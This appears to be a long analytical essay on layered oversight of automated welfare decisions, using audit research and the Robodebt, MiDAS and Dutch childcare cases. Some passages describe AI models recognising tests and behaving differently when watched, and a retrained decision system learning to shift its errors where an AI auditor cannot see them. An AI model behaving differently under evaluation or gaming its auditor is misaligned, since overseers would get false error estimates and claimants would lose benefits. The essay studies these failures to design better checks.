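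A person usually has to oversee the first system, and people may be poor at it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right about 75% of the time. Showing them the model's arguments for both possible answers did not help overall, though it did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, people checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false. H might likewise trust A2 more after a week of reading about it, whether or not A2 was reliable.

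### How simple an overseer can be

The Etzionis' circuit breaker seems to show that an overseer can be much simpler than what it oversees. Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Beer applied to management, explains why the breaker works, even though the law seems to rule out such a simple overseer. Under the law, a regulator with few responses can't control a system that goes wrong in many ways that need different responses. Hundreds of different faults can overload a circuit, but they all raise the current and all call for cutting the power, which is an acceptable result. The breaker therefore doesn't need to tell faults apart, and it needs only two responses, leaving the power on or cutting it.

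Wrongful refusals, by contrast, can't all be detected with a single measurement. One file contains an old address, another a misread payslip, and a third a medical report that contradicts the application form. A1 may only have to pass or flag each file, but it needs a different test for each kind of mistake.

A simple system can compensate for its limits by passing cases it can't handle to a higher tier, as TAO's lowest tier is supposed to do. But TAO performed worse with its weakest models in that tier. Recognising that a case is hard may take much of the ability needed to decide it.

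When a test gives a definite result, checking a decision is easier than making it. The critic in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was cheaper than most of the models it reviewed, but it improved their results because it could run their programs. In one task, a model had written a search pattern for finding dates in a log, and the model's own tests had missed a fault. The critic tried a line with the date in an unusual place, and the pattern failed to find it. Such a test is useful even if the critic couldn't have written the program.

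Some evidence suggests that the advantage shrinks when reviewers cannot run the work as code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a system that helps language models grade solutions to mathematical problems. The system raised the models' agreement with human graders from 54.2% to 63.3% for solutions in code but did not improve it for proofs in ordinary language.

Benefit decisions include work of both kinds. Recalculating a payment from an agreed income resembles running a program, and a simple auditing system could do it reliably. Deciding whether someone is too ill to work resembles grading a written proof, and there A2 may add little beyond a second opinion. For decisions that mix the two, the agency would probably gain more from several narrow checks run in parallel, each with its own data, than from many layers of systems that each reconsider the whole file. In Zhang and colleagues'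 tests, four critics working in parallel were nearly as accurate as four successive rounds (65.8% against 66.1%), at 19% lower total cost.

To choose the number of levels, H has to know how many errors each one catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Measuring either requires cases with known answers. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying the claims of AI agents, points out that if a stronger model supplies those answers, somebody then has to check that model. Planting errors in addresses and arithmetic avoids this, since the people who plant them know what is wrong. For judgements about illness, officials would first have to agree on the right answers, but the six doctors who reviewed TAO often disagreed with one another.

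## Whether passing the audit replaces making good decisions

Once H knows how many errors A1 catches, H will probably use A1's counts to judge D and to pay the firm that builds D. The firm then loses no money when D makes an error that A1 can't detect, so it could earn as much by shifting D's mistakes to kinds A1 misses as by preventing them. Human organisations faced this problem long before software audits existed.

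### When the rule becomes the purpose

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy needs officials to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for doing so. Merton thought that officials gradually come to value the rules for their own sake and forget their purpose, which he called the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because his service on Byrd's expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the rules required. An auditor who compared the decision with the rules would have found no fault.

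Michael Power, the accounting scholar who wrote of a "regress of mistrust", argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing changes organisations in a similar way. Auditors can't examine everything a large organisation does, so they examine the systems it uses to control itself. The organisation then has to build such systems, keep records showing that they work, and arrange its activities so that auditors can check them. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. A compliance office may produce the paperwork while everyone else carries on as before, or people may change their work to suit the audit, as when a teacher spends lessons on whatever an inspector will count.

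Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's article *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) describes what happened when a government attached serious consequences to such counts. In the early 2000s, ministers rated English hospitals and ambulance services largely on whether they met targets, and managers with bad ratings could lose their jobs. Reported waiting times fell sharply. But some ambulance services recorded suspiciously many responses just inside the eight-minute target for urgent calls. Some patients waited in ambulances outside emergency departments because the hospital's four-hour target only started once they were inside. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight.

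Better auditing could have exposed the false ambulance times. It wouldn't have helped at Bristol if the auditors had checked only the figures for new appointments, which may have been accurate.

### Why Chilean buyers avoided auctions

A study of government purchasing in Chile shows that even careful, honest auditors can push an organisation away from its purpose. A Chilean public body can buy through an auction, in which any qualified firm may bid against criteria published in advance, or contract directly with a supplier it chooses. The government wanted more auctions, and officials at the comptroller, the national auditor, assumed that audits, if they had any effect, would encourage auctions.

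Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found the opposite. Because the comptroller chose larger and riskier bodies to audit, they compared similar bodies just above and below a cutoff in a secret score that it used to help it choose in 2011 and 2012. Those just above were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. They spent 7 to 9 points less of their budgets through auctions and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. The cutoff changed whether a body was audited in only about one case in six, so the effect on each of those bodies was probably much larger, though the researchers don't trust their estimates of its size.

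More than half of the shift went to direct contracts that the buyers justified as emergencies. That excuse is hard to check afterwards, and a buyer can make almost any purchase urgent by waiting long enough.

To find out why buyers reacted this way, the researchers had the comptroller conduct extra audits in 2015 and record every check on 105 contracts.

| Average per contract | Direct contract | Auction |
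|---|---|---|
| Checks | 19 | 51 |
| Infractions found | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 12% | 24% |

Under both procedures, auditors found roughly one infraction for every eleven checks. Auctions looked worse mainly because they have more steps, and the auditors checked each step. About 90% of the extra checks concerned the award of the contract, where the two procedures differ most, and few concerned delivery, where they are similar.

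The buyers had reason to avoid infractions. In a survey of 213 purchasing officers, 73% rated the overall consequences of an infraction, such as a reprimand or a damaged career, as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary, though fewer than a fifth thought that one was very likely to lead to dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties. The median officer spent five hours on an auction, which suggests that audits had not left officers too busy to hold them.

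The change reduced the share of spending that attracted more than three competitors by 5 to 8 percentage points, and made firms that had never sold to a given body less likely to win its contracts. Prices rose by 10% to 15% in the small group of products for which the researchers could compare them. The effect on purchasing methods had roughly halved by the second year, perhaps partly because other public bodies heard what the auditors looked for and changed their behaviour.

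### Why audits worked on Indonesian roads

Olken (2007) reached a more favourable result in *Monitoring Corruption*, a field experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Olken measured missing spending by comparing each village's official accounts with independent engineers' estimates of the price and quantity of everything that went into the road.

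Olken measured missing money, whereas Gerardino and colleagues measured how buyers chose suppliers, so the Chilean audits might have reduced theft as well. The people under audit probably also had different ways to respond. Gerardino and colleagues argue that audits distort the choice of procedure only when people have some choice. A village that had to build a road presumably couldn't replace it with a project that involved fewer checks. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing two very different countries and programmes.

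Olken's method is as useful to the benefits agency as his result, because the engineers' estimates didn't depend on what the auditors found. If Olken had counted the auditors' findings instead, a village that learned to hide theft would have looked the same as one that stopped stealing. H has only A1's and A2's findings, so H can't tell the difference.

The experiment also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Encouraging them to take part reduced the money missing from wages but not from materials, which made up three-quarters of spending. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on the experiment and found that participation reduced missing spending only in villages without an audit. They argue that a credible audit from above can discourage people from monitoring for themselves. Caseworkers at the benefits agency might likewise stop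 questioning odd refusals once they hear that two systems check every decision.

### Checks that nobody can see coming

People in Olken's villages knew an audit was certain. An organisation that can't check everything has to keep people from knowing when they'll be checked. Williamson had argued that control loss between the levels of a hierarchy limits how far a firm can grow. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) shows that the height of the hierarchy sets no such limit if employees can't tell when a supervisor is watching, but may set one if they can.

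A simplified version of their model explains the first result. Working costs an employee effort worth *g*, the supervisor checks with probability *p*, and an employee caught idling loses the wage *w*. Working is worthwhile if

p × w > g.

If avoiding a day's effort is worth $20 to an employee and the chance of a check is one in four, any daily wage above $80 is enough to keep the employee working all day, because an employee caught shirking would lose it. The supervisor also works all day, because someone higher up may check. Adding another level doesn't make anyone below work less.

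Now suppose employees can see the supervisor coming and work only while watched. If each supervisor can watch each subordinate for half of the time the supervisor works, and the head of the firm works full time, then the next level works half the time, the level below that a quarter, and the level below that an eighth. This is Williamson's formula with α = 0.5.

A1 earns no wage, so the model applies more directly to the people who operate A1. But H faces a similar problem with the software, because leading AI models can often recognise a test, as Needham and colleagues found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test may still behave normally in it, but if it doesn't, H's estimate of the remaining errors will be wrong by a larger factor in a longer chain. If each auditing system catches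 80% of errors in tests but 60% in ordinary work, 800 of the original 5,000 errors remain after two levels, when H expects 200. After three levels, 320 remain when H expects 40.

The agency can avoid much of this problem by sampling real decisions after D and A1 have processed them. When A1 passes a file on Monday, neither A1 nor its operator can predict whether an officer will draw it for review on Friday.

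But people can learn what auditors look for even when the timing of audits is secret. Chilean buyers couldn't be sure when the next audit would come, and it could cover several years of past contracts. They still learned that auctions attracted more checks. The simplified model rules this out by assuming that any check reveals whether the employee worked. If checks can miss some kinds of bad work, people can learn to do those kinds.

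### Learning what the review will accept

The people who control an organisation are well placed to learn this. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that introduces AI-assisted review in good faith and then loses power to one that wants to escape legal limits. In the model, official actions are clearly permitted, clearly forbidden or contested, and the review passes or flags each one.

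AI systems of this kind give uncertain answers, so an agency that uses one for review has to add fixed thresholds, standard reasons and records. Peterson calls this codification. It makes forbidden actions easier to detect and punish, but it also makes the review more predictable, so officials can revise and resubmit a contested action until it passes. If each version independently has a 1% chance of both passing and doing lasting damage, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% after ten versions and 63% after 100. In an office staffed by people, someone might refuse to cooperate or tell a journalist long before the hundredth attempt.

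In Peterson's model, the new government can escape control through open abuse or through actions that pass review. Leaving out a constant for weaknesses unrelated to the review, the chance that it succeeds is

F = 1 − (1 − V) × e^(−ηxs).

*V* is the chance that open abuse succeeds, *x* is the share of official work that goes through the review, and *s* is the degree of codification, from 0 to 1. The Greek letter η (eta) measures how easily insiders can exploit the review. Codification reduces *V* but increases the chance that harmful actions pass. With the invented values x = 1, η = 0.3 and V = 0.4 × (1 − s)², the results are:

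| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 7% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 20% | 22% |
| 1 | 0% | 26% | 26% |

Early codification reduces the total risk considerably. The final step removes the remaining open abuse but raises the total risk, because more abuse passes review. Anyone who counted only open abuse would see steady improvement.

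Peterson has no data and assumes some of what the model seems to show, namely that codification helps insiders find harmful actions that pass, and that each further step adds less deterrence against open abuse. The model adds the point at which the harm outweighs the benefit. Peterson also accepts that this point may never arrive if more precise rules leave few enough contested cases. A firm that wants a bonus for D is also a much milder threat than a government that wants to escape the law, although both can keep revising until they pass.

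The model's most useful distinction is between two things that codification usually combines: better records for outside overseers, which always reduce the risk in the model, and a more standardised boundary between passing and failing, which always increases it. An agency could therefore keep complete logs and still limit how many trial versions of D its builders may run through A1. Peterson also recommends separating the people who evaluate from those who put decisions into effect, and giving a quick remedy to anyone who contests a harmful action.

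### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, shows how little a formal audit may cover. Langley (2026) lists the main duties in *NYC Local Law 144*. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool to screen people for a job in the city has had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Penalties start at $500.

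The audit measures how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require the auditor to test whether the tool finds people who can do the job. A tool that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1.

Employers also have some control over whether the law applies to them, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer can avoid the audit by keeping a person nominally in charge of each decision, much as a Chilean buyer could avoid checks by declaring an emergency. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others may have broken the law, used no such tool or decided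 that their tool fell outside the definition, and an outsider can't tell which.

The city department that enforces the law also found few problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The audit criticised how the department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. The comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the department had identified one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This outside audit worked well because the comptroller's staff looked at the companies again instead of relying on the department's files.

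Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. In June 2026, Langley still described the law as in force. Stricter enforcement should lead to more audits, but they will measure the same ratios unless the city changes the rules.

### What happens when D learns from A1

The benefits agency could produce a similar result without anybody trying to cheat. D's builders retrain it every month on the decisions A1 flagged, and the agency pays them more when A1 finds fewer errors. Both policies sound sensible, since an agency should learn from its audits.

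Retraining keeps any change to D that reduces the number of flags, whether it makes D more accurate or shifts its decisions to grounds that leave A1 less to check. When D refuses a claim on medical grounds, A1 can compare the doctor's report with the application form and the law. But when D closes a claim because papers are missing, A1 can check only whether the agency asked for them and whether the deadline passed. D may therefore learn to request more papers in difficult cases and close the claim when they don't arrive. These closures would all follow the rules, as Chilean emergency purchases do.

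The effect on the numbers could look like this, leaving A2 aside:

| Per month | Before retraining | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| D's wrong decisions | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Errors A1 finds and the agency corrects | 4,000 | 500 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Uncorrected errors H would expect if A1 still caught 80% | 1,000 | 125 |

D makes fewer mistakes than before, and A1 catches almost 90% fewer of them, so three times as many wrong decisions stand. A1's detection rate has dropped from 80% to about 14%, although A1 hasn't changed. Testing it with old planted errors wouldn't reveal the drop, because A1 still catches 80% of those. A2 wouldn't help much either if it applied the same tests.

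The agency needs a different kind of check, whose results nobody uses to train D. Hiding half of A1's flags from D's builders wouldn't solve the problem, since A1 looks for the same things in both halves. Officers could instead draw 1,000 decisions a month at random from those A1 had passed and decide them afresh. They would find around ten errors in a monthly sample before the retraining and 30 in a sample taken a year later. If that number rises while A1's count falls, D has probably learned to avoid A1's checks.

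Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies for Chile. Auditors could check the same number of steps in each procedure, audit the simpler procedure more often, or examine the reason for choosing it in more depth. The agency could adapt these by sampling more of the claims that D closes for missing papers and asking whether D needed the papers. H should also watch how many claims D closes this way, since a sudden rise would be a warning even if A1 approved every one.

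The officers would also have to telephone some claimants, because the file may not show that the agency sent its request to an old address. In such a case, the file contains a correct letter, a missed deadline and a lawful closure.

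## Whether people harmed by a decision could stop the chain

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt tried to recover welfare overpayments by comparing the earnings recipients had reported with tax records. It asked recipients to explain any difference. If they didn't answer, the government treated the missing reply as evidence of a debt, and software usually sent them a bill. The method was unlawful. Government lawyers had warned of this before the scheme began, and tribunal members rejected its calculations in hundreds of cases, but the government kept sending bills.

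Robodebt and the failed schemes in Michigan and the Netherlands described below each had software at the bottom, a human chain of command above it and outside bodies that could review its decisions. They show where reports of problems stopped being passed on. None had a chain of automated systems auditing one another, so they can't prove that such a chain would fail.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

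Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the government took its income figures from annual tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme got from one to the other:

1. Take the person's employment income for the year from the tax office.
2. Divide it equally among the fortnights of that year.
3. Compare the result with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
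4. If the average is higher, invite the person to show that they didn't under-report their income.
5. If they can't, demand repayment of the benefit they would not have received at the higher income.

Suppose a student earns $26,000 in ten fortnights of full-time work and claims no benefit during that time. For the other sixteen fortnights she studies, earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified benefit rule, she loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. Robodebt would divide $26,000 by 26 and treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight. At that income, her benefit would be

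$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $75.

She would therefore seem to have been overpaid by $425 sixteen times, or $6,800 in total, even though she owes nothing. The scheme also applied a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring her bill to $7,480.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method for the later public inquiry, noted in The Conversation that such steady earnings were unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

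Before Robodebt, the government treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records only as a reason to investigate. Emilios Kyrou, the judge who headed the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, said in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), that a compliance officer used to review the files most likely to contain an overpayment, and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt dropped that step and left recipients to disprove the averaged figure themselves, sometimes for work they had done as long ago as 2010. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the letters didn't explain why or how a debt had arisen, and that for certain periods they gave no phone number.

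### What happened to the warnings

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme, with Human Services running the payments and Social Services in charge of policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. LSJ reports no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. Ministers approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

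The scheme's accuracy and legality had drawn public criticism by the end of 2016. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he warned in 2017 about averaging, though he then thought officials couldn't possibly have done it. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry.

This was the kind of outside review that H's agency lacks, and it failed. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel testimony, later found that Social Services gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but falsely claimed that it concerned a different proposal. Officials withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have exposed the falsehood. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with law and policy, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission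 found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

People who received a bill could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. According to Kyrou, the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and around 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged tax data couldn't prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend and left two of the questions unanswered in its written reply.

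The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge Carney's decision, but the department didn't mention the decision to the tribunal in later cases. The department kept averaging because not every tribunal member had rejected the method. In May 2018, one recommendation was not to appeal, because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions, so the public and other claimants didn't learn of them.

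Few people inside the department seem to have learned of the adverse decisions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read the key 2017 ruling. The royal commission found that nobody had told the department's head about the adverse decisions, although the law required the head to take account of relevant ones. In the preface to the commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes named the Ombudsman and the tribunal among four oversight bodies that had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

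### How it ended and what it cost

Two women who challenged their debts in court did more to stop the scheme than the 431 decisions. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government cancelled the first woman's debt, which left the court with little to decide. During the second woman's case, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. That November, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income and conceded her case, and the court declared her debt unlawful. In 2020, the government announced that it would cancel the other debts and repay the money.

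By then, the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reports. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

News reports put the first class-action settlement at either $1.2 billion or $1.8 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. Claimants received about $112 million in compensation in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. After an appeal, the government agreed to pay another $475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants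 will share it, an average of $3,800 each. The lawyers administering the settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

The officials faced fewer consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. The anti-corruption commission didn't refer either of the two to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to it weren't admissible in a criminal trial.

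### Auditing an unlawful rule

Suppose the department had installed A1 and A2 and set them to check every debt against the scheme's own rules. A1 would have confirmed that the software had used the right tax record, divided the income by 26, sent the letter and waited for the deadline. The student's bill for $7,480 would have passed. If testers had planted bills with faulty arithmetic, A1 would have caught them and scored well. A2 would have produced the same results as A1, even if it came from another company and worked differently, because both applied the same wrong rules. H would then have received a report, accurate by those rules, that almost every debt was correct.

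If A1 had used the statute as its standard, it could have flagged every bill that rested on averaging alone. A capable language model might also have detected that the scheme's rules conflicted with the Act, but the lawyers had already noticed this in 2014. The department would have chosen A1's criteria and could have set them to accept averaging. It had legal advice from 2017 to support this, though the royal commission found that the advice was wrong and its author had been under pressure. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports a similar verdict on the departments' legal teams as a whole.

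A simpler check would have been to draw 1,000 debts at random and obtain the payslips from employers, as compliance officers once did. This would have revealed the student's real income without settling the legal question. The appeals also provided evidence, since 79% of the 545 tribunal decisions that took a position on averaging questioned it. People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so this figure isn't the scheme's error rate, but any auditing system that counted these decisions would have produced an alarming result.

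The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine, and that the government consider giving some body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. These remedies would take the choice of standard partly out of the department's hands. Services Australia notes that the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. But in March 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a law to govern how the public service uses automated decisions.

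### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It compared claims with employers' records and sent an online questionnaire to people whose details didn't match. Many of them had stopped claiming long before and no longer looked at their online accounts. If they didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could decide by itself that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect it from wages and tax refunds. In a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that MiDAS also spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's.

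The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from the system's first 22 months. It reversed about 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. Staff may have made better decisions or received different cases, but their involvement did not prevent thousands of false accusations.

Anyone accused had 30 days to appeal, but some people first heard of the accusation when the state seized their tax refund, long after the deadline. The agency's managers could have switched off the automatic findings at any time. They did so in 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review past cases and refund people. In a separate case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional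 rights. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. For much of the 2010s, it demanded a whole year's allowance back when parents had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or paying slightly less than their own share of the fees. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

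From 2013, a software model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the officials who examined a file received no explanation of its score. The authority held nationality data from municipal population registers, and kept records of second nationalities after it no longer needed them. It also ran a separate list of suspected fraudsters and shared its entries with other public bodies. The Dutch data-protection regulator found that the authority had broken the law in how it used the nationality data and ran the list.

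Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, began to contest the authority's decisions in 2014. The National Ombudsman took up their complaints and in 2017 recommended compensation. The same year, a legal adviser inside the authority reached much the same conclusion in a memo, but her superiors didn't act on it and parliament didn't see it until 2020. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, along with two members of parliament, eventually made the affair a national scandal. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the harsh repayment rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019. After a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", the government resigned in January 2021.

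This case is weaker evidence about automation than the other two. Software selected people for investigation, but officials and judges applied the repayment rule, which would have ruined families even if they had been selected at random.

### Who could have stopped the decisions

These were human failures, in which officials hid advice, misled an Ombudsman and ignored a memo. A1 has no career to protect and could send the same report to everyone. In Robodebt, an auditing system with the right standard and a public report might have saved years. But the people with something to hide would still have chosen the standard and decided who saw the report.

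The cases fit better with the view that only people can answer for decisions, because investigators could at least establish what particular officials knew and did. Yet human responsibility didn't protect anyone while the schemes ran. Australia's ministers and department heads could have stopped Robodebt, but the proposal sent to Cabinet didn't mention averaging, and nobody had told the department's head about the rulings.

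Outsiders helped end all three schemes, which gives some support to the case for review from outside and below. The support is limited because cases that insiders correct quietly rarely become scandals, so a list of scandals makes insiders look worse than they are. Outside review was also slow and often wrong. The Australian Ombudsman cleared an unlawful scheme, and a Dutch court spent years upholding a rule that it later abandoned. A path of reviews of the kind Bendor and Swistak require connected Australian voters to the department throughout, but it took four years to have any effect.

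People complained and often won. But the tribunal made about one decision against averaging for every 900 people from whom the scheme wrongly took money. Even if the department had obeyed each of those rulings, almost nothing would have changed for everyone else.

### How staff absorb a system's errors

Many errors never reach a tribunal because somebody quietly corrects them. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers and social workers, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, effectively make public policy because they decide how general rules apply to particular people. Software can't exercise this discretion if it can't reconsider its criteria for an unusual case.

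*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) argues that automation moves human discretion instead of removing it. It draws on the French sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a state-owned factory where detailed rules governed almost everything except breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained power that nobody had given them. Pääkkönen and colleagues likewise expect discretion in an automated system to concentrate wherever uncertainty remains.

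In Los Angeles, for example, software ranked homeless people for housing, but staff had to record each applicant's answers to a survey, and agencies recorded them differently, partly according to the applicant's attitude. In online piecework, when software judges whether a task is complete, workers lose the supervisor who could have made allowances and have to find out from one another what the software will accept.

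Robodebt moved work in a similar way, leaving the student to establish what she had earned each fortnight because the scheme had not done so.

In the benefits agency, the same process could make D look better than it is. Suppose that clerks who enter claims often notice an out-of-date address and correct it before the file reaches D. The claimants get their money, but the logs show no error, so H has no evidence that the register is unreliable. If H then dismisses the clerks because D makes so few mistakes, wrongful refusals will rise and nobody will know why. The agency could avoid this by recording the clerks' corrections and treating them as findings about the register. Pääkkönen and colleagues similarly suggest that systems record who entered the data, so that analysts can look for systematic differences between the people entering it.

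They also recommend deliberately leaving staff some discretion to handle cases the designers didn't foresee. They admit that they haven't tested these ideas. Their own example from Los Angeles shows the risk that a clerk who can use discretion to help one applicant may also mark down another for being rude, so claimants need a way to challenge the clerk's decisions as well as the software's.

### What Canada's register leaves out

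To challenge a decision, people have to know that software was involved in it. In November 2025, the Canadian government published a register of the AI systems that its departments use or are developing. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 institutions. Government employees are the intended users of about 86% of the systems. The institutions reported that about a fifth of the systems use personal information, and they didn't specify the data at all for almost a quarter.

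The register's entries describe what each system does and how much work it should save. They rarely mention how staff learn to interpret its output, how often it is wrong or what an officer should do when it seems mistaken. For example, the border agency's tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller couldn't learn from it whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically leads to a search.

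Some systems may be missing. Das and colleagues couldn't find Chinook, although it may appear under another name. Lawyers and researchers have criticised this tool, which is used to process visa and permit applications. Das and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a publicly available assessment, even though a federal directive requires departments to complete and publish one.

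Das and colleagues studied what the register contains, not how the systems perform, so the border agency may have excellent procedures that it didn't describe. But claimants can't use a procedure they don't know about. Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes systems visible but gives people no way to contest a decision. Robodebt's entry in such a register might have looked acceptable, describing it as a tool that compares reported income with tax data to identify possible overpayments.

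### What a usable appeal needs

The woman whom D refused housing benefit would need notice of the decision, reasons she could dispute, and a reviewer with the power to reverse it. The other people whom D refused for the same reason would need a way to benefit from her success.

Notifying the person would be difficult because the agency would send its letter to the incorrect address in the register. MiDAS failed in much the same way when it put questionnaires in accounts that people had abandoned. The agency should therefore try another way to reach the person, such as a phone call, before it treats silence as an answer. The time limit for an appeal should start when the person learns of the decision.

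A reason is useful if it includes the fact that decided the case. If the agency writes "the national register lists you at 12 Mill Lane", the woman knows which document to send. She can't tell what to correct if it writes only "You do not meet the residence condition". Robodebt's letters referred people to the tax data but didn't explain the averaging, so the student could have confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year without realising that the department had averaged the figure. The agency should also have to prove its case when it claims money back, because it has the power to ask an employer for old payslips that a former student may no longer have.

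The reviewer must be able to look beyond the file and change the result. Australia's tribunal could do both, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* describes the tribunal's decisions as legally binding and enforceable. The agency should also not take people's money during the review. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it.

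What Australia lacked was a route from one successful appeal to all the similar cases. According to the minister's account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the government could have appealed against the rulings or changed its policy, but it chose to pretend that they weren't happening. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, under a law that tries to close off this option. Kyrou describes five of its mechanisms:

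- The tribunal's leaders must look for systemic problems in the cases they hear, and its president must report them to ministers and agencies.
- The president can send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must consider in similar cases.
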